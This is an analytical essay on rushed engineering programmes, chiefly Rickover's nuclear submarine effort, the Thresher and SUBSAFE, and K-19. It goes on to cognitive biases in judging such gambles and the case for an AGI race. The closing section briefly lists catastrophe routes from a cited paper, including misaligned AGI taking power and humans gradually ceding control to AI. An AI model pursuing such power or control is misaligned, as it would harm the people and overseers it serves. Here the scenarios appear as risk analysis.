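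The Navy's ship designers thought Rickover's date was impossible. They expected the prototype to be ready in May 1952, and allowed 4 months to prove it, 12 to design the ship and 36 to build it, which put completion in September 1956. They then found a way to compress these steps and finish in June 1955, but Rickover still insisted on overlapping them.

Rickover gained only five months over the compressed plan. But the prototype first produced power on 31 May 1953, about a year later than the designers had assumed. If each step had waited for the one before, the ship would have slipped by the same amount, to about mid-1956 on the compressed plan or September 1957 on the original one. Overlapping the work therefore saved roughly 17 to 32 months.

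Rickover bet that a small, powerful reactor was physically possible. If he had been wrong, the Navy would have had a useless hull. The risk was mostly financial, like paying for vaccine doses before the trials had finished, because the crew would not go to sea until the reactor had run on land.

Rickover also had a second design, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium that General Electric was developing. The Westinghouse plant used water under high pressure to carry heat from the reactor to a steam generator, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbines. Sodium carries heat well without high pressure, but it reacts violently with water. The Navy planned a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, around the sodium reactor.

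The two designs did not stay fully separate. Rickover had wanted the Navy's yard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, to build one of the submarines, but its commander would not spare the staff. Electric Boat built both, so a fault at its yard could affect both.

### The run in the desert

The prototype reached full power in late June 1953. The engineers had planned a 48-hour run, then decided that 24 hours would give them the data they needed. Rickover overruled them and ordered a 100-hour run, long enough for a submarine to cross the Atlantic. The crew marked the imaginary ship's position on a chart.

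After about 60 hours the electrical generators began to malfunction, the nuclear instruments became erratic and a large coolant pump made strange noises. Staff asked to shut the plant down, but Rickover, who was back in Washington, refused. The Idaho National Laboratory, whose site held the prototype, adds that a steam generator developed small leaks and that the plant completed the crossing in 96 hours, though not entirely at full power.

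Hewlett and Duncan defend the decision by arguing that the faults threatened the machinery, not the reactor. They are probably right about the leaks, but less obviously right about a noisy coolant pump and unreliable nuclear instruments, since operators need the pumps to cool the reactor and the instruments to monitor it. The laboratory acknowledges in its account that an accident could have made a nuclear navy politically impossible. The decision is the clearest case in which Rickover may have accepted more danger than he had to, and the good result does not prove him right.

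But there was a strong argument for pushing the plant hard. It stood in the Idaho desert, where engineers could walk away from it and repair it, as NASA's engineers could when they fired complete rocket stages on the ground. Running it hard could reveal a faulty pump before one failed in a submarine under the Atlantic.

### Suppliers, crews and a warehouse of mixed pipe

Rickover's staff in Washington checked designs themselves instead of leaving this to contractors. According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, a supplier brought Rickover a supposedly shockproof electrical box during the war, and he threw it against a radiator, where it shattered. He had his site manager in Idaho send him a private letter every week about whatever was going wrong, and he expected each letter to report something. He personally interviewed the officers of the *Nautilus*. They and the crew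 spent a year studying mathematics, physics and reactor engineering, then helped to start the prototype reactor.

Rickover was equally blunt with company presidents. In August 1952 he told the head of Electric Boat's parent company that the yard was still working as if it were building ordinary submarines. Within three months the company had abolished the job of the yard's general manager and put a new man in charge.

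The yard still made a serious mistake. In September 1954 a steam pipe burst on the *Nautilus* during dockside tests. Time's *Pipe Trouble* explains that Electric Boat had mixed two kinds of pipe in its warehouses. The design called for seamless pipe, but the pipe that burst had a welded seam that could not take the pressure. The yard had also installed the mixed pipe in the *Seawolf*.

Henry Nardone, a project officer on the *Nautilus*, says in the U.S. Navy's *USS Nautilus Plankowner Shares Experience Working on Boat, with Rickover* (2014) that workers replaced all the piping in the engine room with new seamless pipe. They did so because nobody could tell a good pipe from a bad one without destroying it. The Navy estimated a delay of at least three months, according to a newspaper report reprinted in theleansubmariner's *What's that hissing sound* (2024). Tests had been due to begin in late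 October, and the *Nautilus* sailed less than three months after that.

The burst pipe was in the steam plant and was unrelated to the reactor, but it was a near miss, because the same failure in a submerged submarine could have filled the engine room with steam. Rickover's controls had not prevented the wrong pipe from being installed. Once the Navy knew that some pipes were suspect, though, it responded well by treating them all as suspect, even with the deadline only three months away.

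### The *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

The Navy did not apply the same rule to the *Thresher*, a newer nuclear submarine. It sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard.

Investigators concluded that a pipe carrying seawater had probably failed in the engine room. Spray would have shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to drive upwards. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the strainers in the lines. Some analysts of the underwater sound recordings argue that the accident began with an electrical fault and that no pipe burst. In both accounts, the submarine lost power at depth and could not shed ballast water fast enough.

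Many of the Thresher's seawater pipes had silver-brazed joints, in which a film of melted silver alloy holds the parts together. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher* reports that one of these joints failed aboard her in May 1961. Rickover responded by requiring welded joints in every nuclear system exposed to seawater and in all piping that passed through the reactor compartment, including pipes outside his responsibility. The brazed joints stayed in the rest of the submarine.

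In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last overhaul, shipyard workers used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, as many as they could without delaying the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, she had gone to sea with more than 400 bad joints. Leaving the other joints untested traded safety for speed, and it was a bad decision given what the yard knew at the time, because the sample had already shown that those joints were dangerous.

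Contrasting Rickover's careful rules with the careless ones for the rest of the submarine is partly fair, since both standards existed in one hull. But his reactor was involved in the loss too. The procedures for restarting it after a shutdown were slow because they put protecting the reactor first, and his organisation shortened them after the loss. Invention & Technology quotes a critic who objects that, to protect overall safety, "you can't compartmentalize". A rule that makes the reactor safer can make the submarine less safe if it needs power to stay afloat.

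Later in 1963 the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification scheme covering everything that keeps seawater out of a submarine or helps it recover from flooding. Builders must keep records that trace each part from the manufacture of its material to its installation. The Navy does not certify a submarine without these records, even if it appears sound. The scheme adds to the cost of every submarine.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had put off much of her SUBSAFE work to get her back into service sooner, so she was not fully certified. Nobody has established why she sank, so the loss is weak evidence that the missing work would have saved her.

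The record also makes the scheme look slightly better than it was, because many of the submarines lost earlier were primitive. The scheme's paperwork has sometimes been unreliable. From 1985 to 2017 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for steel castings that went into submarine hulls. Toughness is the property that the Liberty ships' steel had lacked in the cold. The castings are not known to have sunk a submarine or killed anyone, perhaps because the Navy's designs had enough margin.

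### K-19

The Soviet missile submarine K-19 shows how rushing a reactor could harm the crew. Soviet leaders wanted an answer to the American submarines that carried Polaris missiles, and the yard took about 25 months from laying K-19's keel to commissioning. Electric Boat had taken 31 months from keel laying to first voyage for the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine.

On 4 July 1961, in the North Atlantic, a leak in the cooling circuit of one of K-19's two reactors caused the pressure to collapse. The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat. An hour after shutdown, a reactor of that size, about 70 megawatts, still gives off roughly 1 megawatt of heat, enough to damage the fuel if nothing carries it away. K-19 had no separate emergency cooling system. Its engineers went into the reactor compartment in short shifts and welded a makeshift pipe to bring in water.

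The improvised cooling system on the Soviet submarine K-19 worked, but eight of the men who worked on it died of radiation sickness within about three weeks. Many accounts add 14 deaths over the next two years, though the link to radiation is less certain for those. Defense Media Network calls a nuclear plant at sea "terribly unforgiving of any shortcoming in quality control". Accounts of the original fault differ, but most blame damage during construction or testing.

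The Soviet Navy spent about two years replacing the reactors. Suppose fitting emergency cooling at the start would have taken three months (an invented figure). Leaving it out would then have saved time on average only if it added less than a one-in-eight chance of such an accident.

The Soviet programme also had a land prototype, which started up at Obninsk in 1956, so having a prototype does not explain Rickover's success. The more important differences were K-19's lack of an emergency system and the quality of the work. The Soviet Union also started later and had less money and industrial capacity, so K-19 does not show how an American programme would have turned out with American funding but lower standards.

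The Soviet navy had another submarine accident in 1985, when ten people died during the refuelling of K-431 in a shipyard near Vladivostok.

### What the money bought

Hewlett and Duncan dispute the most common objection to using Rickover as a model, that he had whatever he needed. They write that the Navy never gave him open-ended funds or overriding priority. They do describe the support he got from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that paid for reactor development, as generous. The Eisenhower administration cancelled his aircraft carrier reactor in 1953. By Hewlett and Duncan's figures, the propulsion plants of the first 30 nuclear ships cost just over $500 million, about a fifth of what the Navy spent on shipbuilding in 1962 alone.

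Their comparison with another reactor supports the objection more than they acknowledge. The Commission's materials testing reactor, also in Idaho, took six years, while the Mark I took four. But research and development cost $47 million for the Mark I and about a third of that for the testing reactor. On average, Rickover spent nearly $12 million a year and the other team less than $3 million. The Mark I was a harder job, since it had to fit in a submarine and produce useful power. Still, better management alone can't explain the two-year difference.

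Money did not guarantee success, either. Between 1946 and 1961 the government spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber and never flew one. The task was harder than powering a submarine, because an aircraft can't easily carry heavy radiation shielding. The U.S. Naval Institute (1960) published an article saying that the submarine programme's success had "justified many times over the large expenditures". The same could have been written about the bomber only if it had flown.

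The sodium reactor is a closer comparison, because it had the same manager, Commission and shipyard. By early 1953 it was two years behind the water reactor. The *Seawolf* went into service with it in 1957, but the steam plant had leaked, and Rickover ended the work and had a water reactor installed in its place. Careful management was not enough to make the sodium plant early or good. Rickover got a plant that was both by choosing the more tractable design, and developing two designs let him see both before he chose.

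From these comparisons, I think resources created most of the time gained, and rigour protected it by keeping accidents small. Starting to build the hull before the prototype had run saved the 17 to 32 months, and a less careful manager with the same money and permission could have done that too. The burst pipe delayed the ship by less than three months, whereas a reactor accident could have ended the programme.

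The small size of naval reactors made this easier. An hour after shutdown, a large modern power station reactor gives off about 40 times as much heat as K-19's did. But K-19 shows that small size alone does not make a reactor safe.

### One man's power

Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and used each to press the other. In July 1950, speaking for the Commission, he promised the reactor for a fixed date, so the Navy's ship designers had to have a hull ready in time. Engineers who wanted to stop the prototype, or officials who wanted a slower schedule, had few ways to overrule him.

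The Navy's promotion boards passed Rickover over twice, which would have forced him to retire in 1953. The foreword to Duncan's later history of the programme treats this as an attempt by fellow engineers to get rid of him. The Senate held up 39 other promotions until the Navy found a way to keep him, and he stayed in charge until 1982. Nardone recalled that during his own job interview at Westinghouse, Rickover telephoned the interviewer to say that the company should not make Nardone an offer yet. Only two people had known about the interview. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, Electric Boat's owner, whose work he had supervised.

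Supporters answer that someone had to be able to refuse bad work, and that rotating officers frequently would have left nobody accountable. The programme has kept its reactor safety record under successors serving nominal eight-year terms, so the record did not depend only on Rickover. His rules and training seem to have mattered more in the long run than his temper.

Critics also accuse him of blocking later designs. In the late 1960s he fought for a fast attack submarine, which became the *Los Angeles* class, over a rival concept that Navy designers preferred. People still dispute whether the alternative would have been better. Trying a variety of designs also had dangers. The Soviet Navy tried a reactor cooled with liquid lead and bismuth in the submarine K-27, and an accident in 1968 killed nine of the crew.

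### The reactor that power stations inherited

In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argues that the Navy's early choice of reactor fixed the direction of civil nuclear power. Builders learn from each new plant, which makes the next one cheaper, while designs that nobody builds stay expensive and uncertain. A small early lead can therefore become permanent, even if the design is not the best. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and include the submarine type, now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors.

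The submarine programme's influence on civilian nuclear power is well documented. After cancelling the carrier reactor in 1953, the administration let the Commission turn the work into a civilian plant, which Rickover and Westinghouse built at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and which opened in 1957. The government had also dropped a sodium-cooled civilian project that spring to save money. Nobody had compared the reactor types and found pressurised water the best for generating electricity. Hewlett and Duncan, who are sympathetic to Rickover, agree that water reactors might not have dominated American development without the *Nautilus* and Shippingport.

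A submarine needs a compact reactor and can afford expensive fuel, whereas a power station has plenty of room and has to sell its electricity. Alvin Weinberg, who helped invent the water reactor, later argued that a strong building could reliably contain an accident in a small plant, but that nobody could be as sure of this once companies had scaled the design up to a thousand megawatts of electricity.

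The argument that another reactor type would have done better is weaker. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, with long delays and high costs, and then chose a water reactor for Sizewell B. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969. Canada succeeded with heavy-water reactors, so the lock-in was never complete. Cowan can answer that the rivals lacked the experience that water reactors had gained, but this also means nobody can test his claim. Hewlett and Duncan doubt that concentrating on more advanced types would have produced as many working plants.

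If Cowan is right, the Navy's speed mostly harmed electricity customers and engineers whose designs went unbuilt, and the harm came years after the *Nautilus* sailed. Rickover could hardly have considered that harm in 1950, when the United States had no civil nuclear industry. Officials could have considered it by 1953, since they were choosing a reactor for power stations and had no military deadline. A second civilian prototype of another type would have cost tens of millions of dollars and would not have affected the submarine program.

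### Was a trade necessary?

For the reactors, the Navy's record supports the view that a programme can be fast without accepting much more danger to people. The possible exception is the 1953 run, but the Navy could have skipped the extra hours without missing its date. To move quickly, it risked wasting money, considered fewer designs, and gave Rickover a degree of authority that would have been dangerous in a worse engineer's hands.

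Rickover worked in unusually favourable conditions. Physicists had already shown that a chain reaction worked, funding was steady, and he could have moved the deadline. He could also test a complete plant where a failure would harm few people. The RAF had none of these advantages when it shortened its pilots' training in 1940. The managers who overhauled the *Thresher* had most of them, but they lacked a rule that a failed sample must keep the ship from sailing.

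## How hindsight, outcomes and missing cases distort the verdicts

Rickover refused to stop the prototype run in 1953, and the reactor survived. If a pump had failed and damaged the fuel, people would probably call the same decision reckless, even though he would have known exactly as much when he made it. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome changes such judgments. The surviving historical record is also not a fair sample of the gambles people took, so even an unbiased judge can draw the wrong lesson from the famous ones.

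### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003) demonstrated it with a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of students read only the passage and estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. In one run, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%.

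Fischhoff repeated this with other events and students. In all 24 comparisons, students rated the ending they had read as likelier, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts they thought important. Those who read of a British victory gave much more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. When Fischhoff told new students to answer as if they did not know the ending, their estimates were still 9.2 points above those of students who had read no ending.

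He suggests that people fit the ending into everything else they know about the event without noticing. He also suggests that they reason backwards from the ending, which can hide other ways events might have gone, much as solving a maze backwards hides the wrong turnings that someone starting at the entrance might take. A historian of an accident faces a similar problem, because the warnings that preceded it stand out, while equally strong warnings that no accident followed are left out of the account.

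Hindsight bias is smaller and less reliable than its fame suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. That corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.35 standard deviations between the judgments of people who know the outcome and those who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that the bias might change no one's decisions in some conditions and the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people in others.

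Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people on the version in which participants try to ignore the ending, and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same version with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the gap was only 0.12. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it, though their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards it.

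So nobody can assume that a particular historian has the bias, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. A rise of ten points also changes the verdict only when the decision was close. The shortcut in the earlier invented example was worth taking if the chance of an accident was below 30%. An average hindsight effect would reverse the verdict on a programme whose real chance of an accident was 25%, but not on one whose chance was 5%. The original experiment is little help with dangers of 1 in 100 or less, because the least likely ending in it started at about 6%.

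In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) argue that later knowledge is useful for current and future decisions but misleads people when they use it to judge what someone should have known in the past. For example, a shipbuilder in 1955 should have tested his steel for brittleness in the cold, but it doesn't follow that a shipbuilder in 1941 should have done so.

Psychologists have also long suspected that hindsight bias makes people overconfident in their next decision, which would be dangerous for officials whose last gamble had worked. But Silverstein (2025), who set out to test this in the doctoral dissertation *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier evidence for it.

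### Outcome bias

Outcome bias affects how people rate a decision rather than how they estimate the odds. To isolate it, an experimenter has to give people all the odds the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey did this with the heart patient whose operation had an 8% death rate. Their 20 students rated the physician's decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

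Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the test online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Among people who said the outcome should not count, it was still 0.64, but that figure comes from only 44 people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

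The replication used one medical story and gave every participant either a good or a bad ending, so it can't show whether success raised the rating or failure lowered it. Most of its participants also said outcomes should count, whereas seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said they should not. Some people may use "a good decision" to mean one that worked.

Baron and Hershey avoided this difficulty in another experiment by asking people whom they would trust with the next choice. Their subjects, students in Baron's course on decision making, imagined sharing the winnings of another student who drew cards from two decks. A red card won $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black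 card is a reason to switch, so switching made more sense for a student who had lost the first draw than for one who had won it. But after two wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Outcome bias can also make caution look better. In another experiment, a man took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. People rated his choice higher when they learned that the gamble would have lost. Similarly, NASA's careful ground tests of the Saturn V probably look wiser because the N1, which skipped them, kept blowing up.

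In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) tested for hindsight bias and outcome bias in judgments of a real decision. Two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked 282 people in Britain and Germany to rate the 2005 decision to award the Games to London. People rated the decision more highly if they thought the Games had gone well, and also if they thought the success had been foreseeable. The second effect did not explain the first. This suggests that a historian who has estimated the original odds correctly may still mark a decision down for its result. The study was correlational, though, and people who had liked the choice of London in 2005 may have enjoyed the Games more because of it.

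### When the result is fair evidence

As Baron and Hershey acknowledge, a result is some evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. The strength of that evidence depends on how common disasters are. In an invented example, careful managers run half of all hurried programmes and 10% of theirs end in disaster, while careless managers run the other half and 40% of theirs do. After a disaster, the chance that the manager was careless rises from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. After a success, it falls only to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

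When disasters are uncommon, a disaster is fairly strong evidence of a bad decision, but a success is only weak evidence of a good one. People who cite a hurried programme's success as proof that its managers chose well are relying on that weak evidence. Once documents show what the odds were, the outcome is no longer evidence either way.

Baron and Hershey also accept that it can make sense to punish people more severely for worse results, because courts can rarely establish what someone knew and the damage is a clue to how negligent that person was. An agency might therefore reasonably dismiss a manager after an accident even if a historian with access to the files would clear him.

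### Near misses read as successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge lucky escapes. Participants, who included NASA staff, read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped a review under time pressure and left a possible design fault uninvestigated. In one version, nothing went wrong. In another, the fault appeared and the mission failed. In the third, the fault appeared but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. Participants rated the manager who escaped by luck about as highly as the one who had no trouble, and well above the one whose mission failed.

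Dillon and Tinsley also asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely storm. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through similar storms were more willing to drive, although everyone was given the same odds of damage. A near miss therefore affects the next decision as well as the verdict on the last one. But in later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took more precautions when the account of a near miss stressed how close it had come to causing harm.

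Surviving a risk is some evidence that the risk was small, but people tend to read too much into it. The space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. If the risk of losing it had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been only 8% (0.9²⁴), so the record was good evidence against so high a risk. At the working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance was 79%. At the managers' 1 in 100,000, it was almost 100%. The record was therefore little help in choosing between the two estimates, which differed by a factor of a thousand. The marks of hot gas on the recovered seals were better evidence, and they supported the engineers.

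### The gambles nobody recorded

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from cases that lasted or succeeded without seeing the failures. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), by the management researcher Jerker Denrell, explains how it works in business. Firms that take large risks tend either to do very well or to collapse. The collapsed firms disappear, so the surviving risk-takers rank near the top in a survey of existing firms. Risk-taking can look profitable even if it lowers the average result.

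Suppose governments and firms take 100 hurried gambles and 30 succeed. If histories record every success but only one in five of the 70 failures, they will show 30 successes in 44 cases, or 68%. Suppose also that 50 of 100 cautious programmes succeed, and that histories record all 100 because a cautious failure usually leaves behind an organisation that can describe it. A reader would conclude that haste works 68% of the time and caution 50%, when haste actually works 30% of the time.

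The size of the error depends on the share of failures that the record includes, which nobody knows. The hurried gambles would appear to succeed 46% of the time if the record included half the failures, and 81% of the time if it included one in ten.

Quiet failures are the easiest to overlook. More people remember the Covid-19 vaccines that worked than remember that Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, abandoned both its candidates in January 2021, or that Australia dropped one from the University of Queensland because it made some recipients test falsely positive for HIV. Governments also hide failures. The Soviet Union kept the R-16 explosion and the Kyshtym accident secret for about thirty years, so a Western historian writing about Soviet haste in 1970 would have known a good deal about the bomb and the missiles but had almost no official information about either disaster.

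Public deaths have the opposite effect. Investigators write thousands of pages about a lost shuttle, but nobody investigates a launch that went ahead under the same pressure and returned safely. If histories recorded every failure among the 100 gambles but only one success in five, the record would show 6 successes in 76 cases, or 8%. The same gambles can therefore appear to have succeeded 68% or 8% of the time, so anyone citing a list of cases needs to know which outcomes are likely to be missing from it. Spaceflight histories probably leave out successes, while product histories probably leave out abandoned products.

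### Catastrophes that would leave no historian

A catastrophe that killed everyone would never appear in any record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). If *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and *Q* the chance that observers would exist afterwards, then the chance that observers find such a catastrophe in their past is

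*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If 100 planets like the Earth each had a 50% chance of a giant impact, and a 10% chance of still having observers after one, we would expect observers on the 50 planets that escaped and on 5 that did not. Only 5 of those 55 planets, or 9%, would have an impact in their past, so observers who took that share as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. Ćirković and colleagues applied this argument to natural dangers such as asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions.

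If the observer selection argument is sound, its force depends on how complete the destruction would be. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so observer selection does little to explain why nobody remembers one after 1945. Accidents in hurried programmes have so far killed at most some thousands of people. Among the dangers of these programmes, the argument applies only to the risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would have survived to record that outcome, so the best evidence that the test was safe in this respect is the physicists' calculation, which they could check without running the risk.

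Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that the supposed bias does not exist. The usual argument against the shadow is that survival is evidence of lower risk. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner whom fifty marksmen all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had meant to miss. Likewise, people who survive a dangerous test have some reason to think it was less dangerous than they feared.

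Suppose a test had either a 50% or a 1% chance of killing everyone, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. If survival counts as evidence, the chance that the test was the very dangerous kind falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.495), or about 34%. If survival does not count, because nobody could have observed anything else, the chance stays at 50%. Philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, but the objectors seem to have the stronger argument here, since the prisoner's suspicion is hard to fault. Even so, 34% is not reassuring, and one survived gamble is at best weak evidence of safety on either view.

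A long record of survival is stronger evidence than a short one. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used humanity's roughly 200,000 years of existence to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They considered observer selection (only a surviving species can make such an estimate) and thought it unlikely to change the result. Their method can't be used for new technologies, which have no such record.

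### Standards for saying what would have happened

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six standards for judging what-if claims. The table applies them to the claim that the United States would have attacked the Soviet Union if the Soviets had built their first atomic bomb two years later.

| Standard | What it asks for | Applied to the Soviet bomb |
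|---|---|---|
| Clarity | An exact statement of what changes and what follows | First test in August 1951, and an American nuclear attack before then |
| Logical consistency | A change that does not undermine the rest of the argument | A Soviet government that delayed plutonium to protect villagers might have acted differently abroad too |
| Historical consistency | As few altered facts as possible | Losing the information from Klaus Fuchs is a smaller change than making Beria care about the villagers |
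| Theoretical consistency | Links that fit well-supported theories | Theories disagree about when a stronger state attacks a rising rival |
| Statistical consistency | Links that fit known frequencies | States have bombed rivals' reactors, but none has used nuclear weapons to stop a rival's programme |
| Projectability | Links with other consequences that one can check | American leaders should have been preparing an attack between 1945 and 1949, and they were not |

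The claim does worst on the last of these standards, which is the most useful because it replaces an untestable event with a testable one. The standards still leave room for opinion. Tetlock found in 1998 that experts on world politics readily accepted that history had nearly gone another way when this protected their theories, and resisted the idea when it threatened them.

Imagining alternatives can also go too far. In a 2001 study, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found that when experts broke a violent ending to the Cuban missile crisis into increasingly specific scenarios, their estimates of its probability rose, though they had learned nothing new about the crisis. The exercise can therefore overcorrect for the feeling that the outcome was inevitable, making almost any outcome seem possible.

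### Practical checks

The most useful check is to reconstruct what people knew from documents they wrote before the result. According to Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them rebuild the earlier point of view might reduce it. Roese and Vohs report that considering other possible causes of an outcome reduces the bias. There is some evidence that people can adjust for it when asked directly. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome put its chance at 59% in hindsight, then at 49% when the experimenters asked for a foresight estimate.

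Records made at the time, such as Russell Alexander's 1976 letter objecting to the swine flu plan, are better than any such effort of imagination. A written prediction is useful because other people can read it, but writing it down may not change how the writer feels about the result. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study, by Hartmut Blank and others, of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. The study found no relation between whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and how expected they said their findings were.

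Historians should choose cases by the decision, not the result. To show how often a shortcut works, they need a list of everyone who took it, not just the famous accidents or triumphs. Thompson's study of the Los Angeles shipyard comes close, because it covers 306 Liberty ships whether or not they cracked. For rockets, the equivalent would be a list of every first stage that flew without a full ground firing. Where no complete list exists, a historian can give a range, as with the 46% and 81% above, instead of the single rate that the surviving cases suggest.

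The count needs to cover the defeated country's hurried projects, such as the He 162, as well as programmes that governments cancelled before outsiders had heard of them. It should also include the people who bore the danger without sharing the benefit, because their losses are often recorded in different archives from the programme's achievements, or not at all.

Finally, a verdict should include its date, because some harms are discovered only years later. A verdict on DDT written in 1946 would have come twenty years before anyone measured the damage to birds' eggshells. How long to wait depends on the kind of harm. Side effects of vaccines have mostly appeared within weeks, so six years is a long time for detecting those of the Covid-19 vaccines. That would have been much too short for asbestos, whose cancers usually take decades to appear.

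## What the cases support in arguments for racing to build AI

People who want the United States to race for advanced AI often cite these programmes as precedents, usually the ones that worked. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of mental work. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Rebecca Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

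That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to the Common Dreams opinion column *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). The mission mainly aims to use AI to speed up scientific research, so the comparison is looser than the Commission's. Others have called for an Operation Warp Speed for AI, although the original programme mostly risked money.

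### The argument at its strongest

The best argument for racing does not claim that racing is safe. It claims that a rival's lead would be worse than the added danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but set out the case for it carefully. It makes four assumptions:

1. Building AGI soon is feasible.
2. A country that controls AGI when its competitors do not can dominate them.
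3. National security and prosperity depend on which country that is.
4. Some other country is racing already, or will.

Supporters add that racing would bring AGI's benefits sooner. They also argue that slowing down would delay alignment research, which aims to make AI act as its designers intend, because that research depends on having more capable systems to study. Finally, they argue that once AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might quickly become decisive.

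Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view with the following payoffs to one country, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country races** | 4 | 2 |
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

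The argument for racing also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with domination by a rival. Suppose racing cuts the chance of domination by 20 percentage points. If the two outcomes would be equally bad, racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 20 points to the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the limit is 2 points.

### What the critics change in the payoffs

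The table leaves out the danger that racing creates for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores are real quantities and that each country that races lowers both countries' scores by *d*. If the rival holds back, racing scores 4 − *d* and holding back scores 3, so holding back is better once *d* exceeds 1. If the rival races, racing scores 2 − 2*d* and holding back scores −*d*, so racing is better as long as *d* is below 2. When *d* is between 1 and 2, each country does best by doing what the other does. Above 2, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

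The middle case is a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a dilemma of this kind, and that the same assumptions that make racing attractive also make it dangerous. If a technology could give one country total victory, its rivals would have a reason to attack before it was finished. The technology would also be hard to control, and it would concentrate enough power to threaten the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

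Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AGI with the wrong goals takes power.
- The people who control AGI use it to dominate others.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions accumulate until societies collapse.
- People gradually hand over control to AI.

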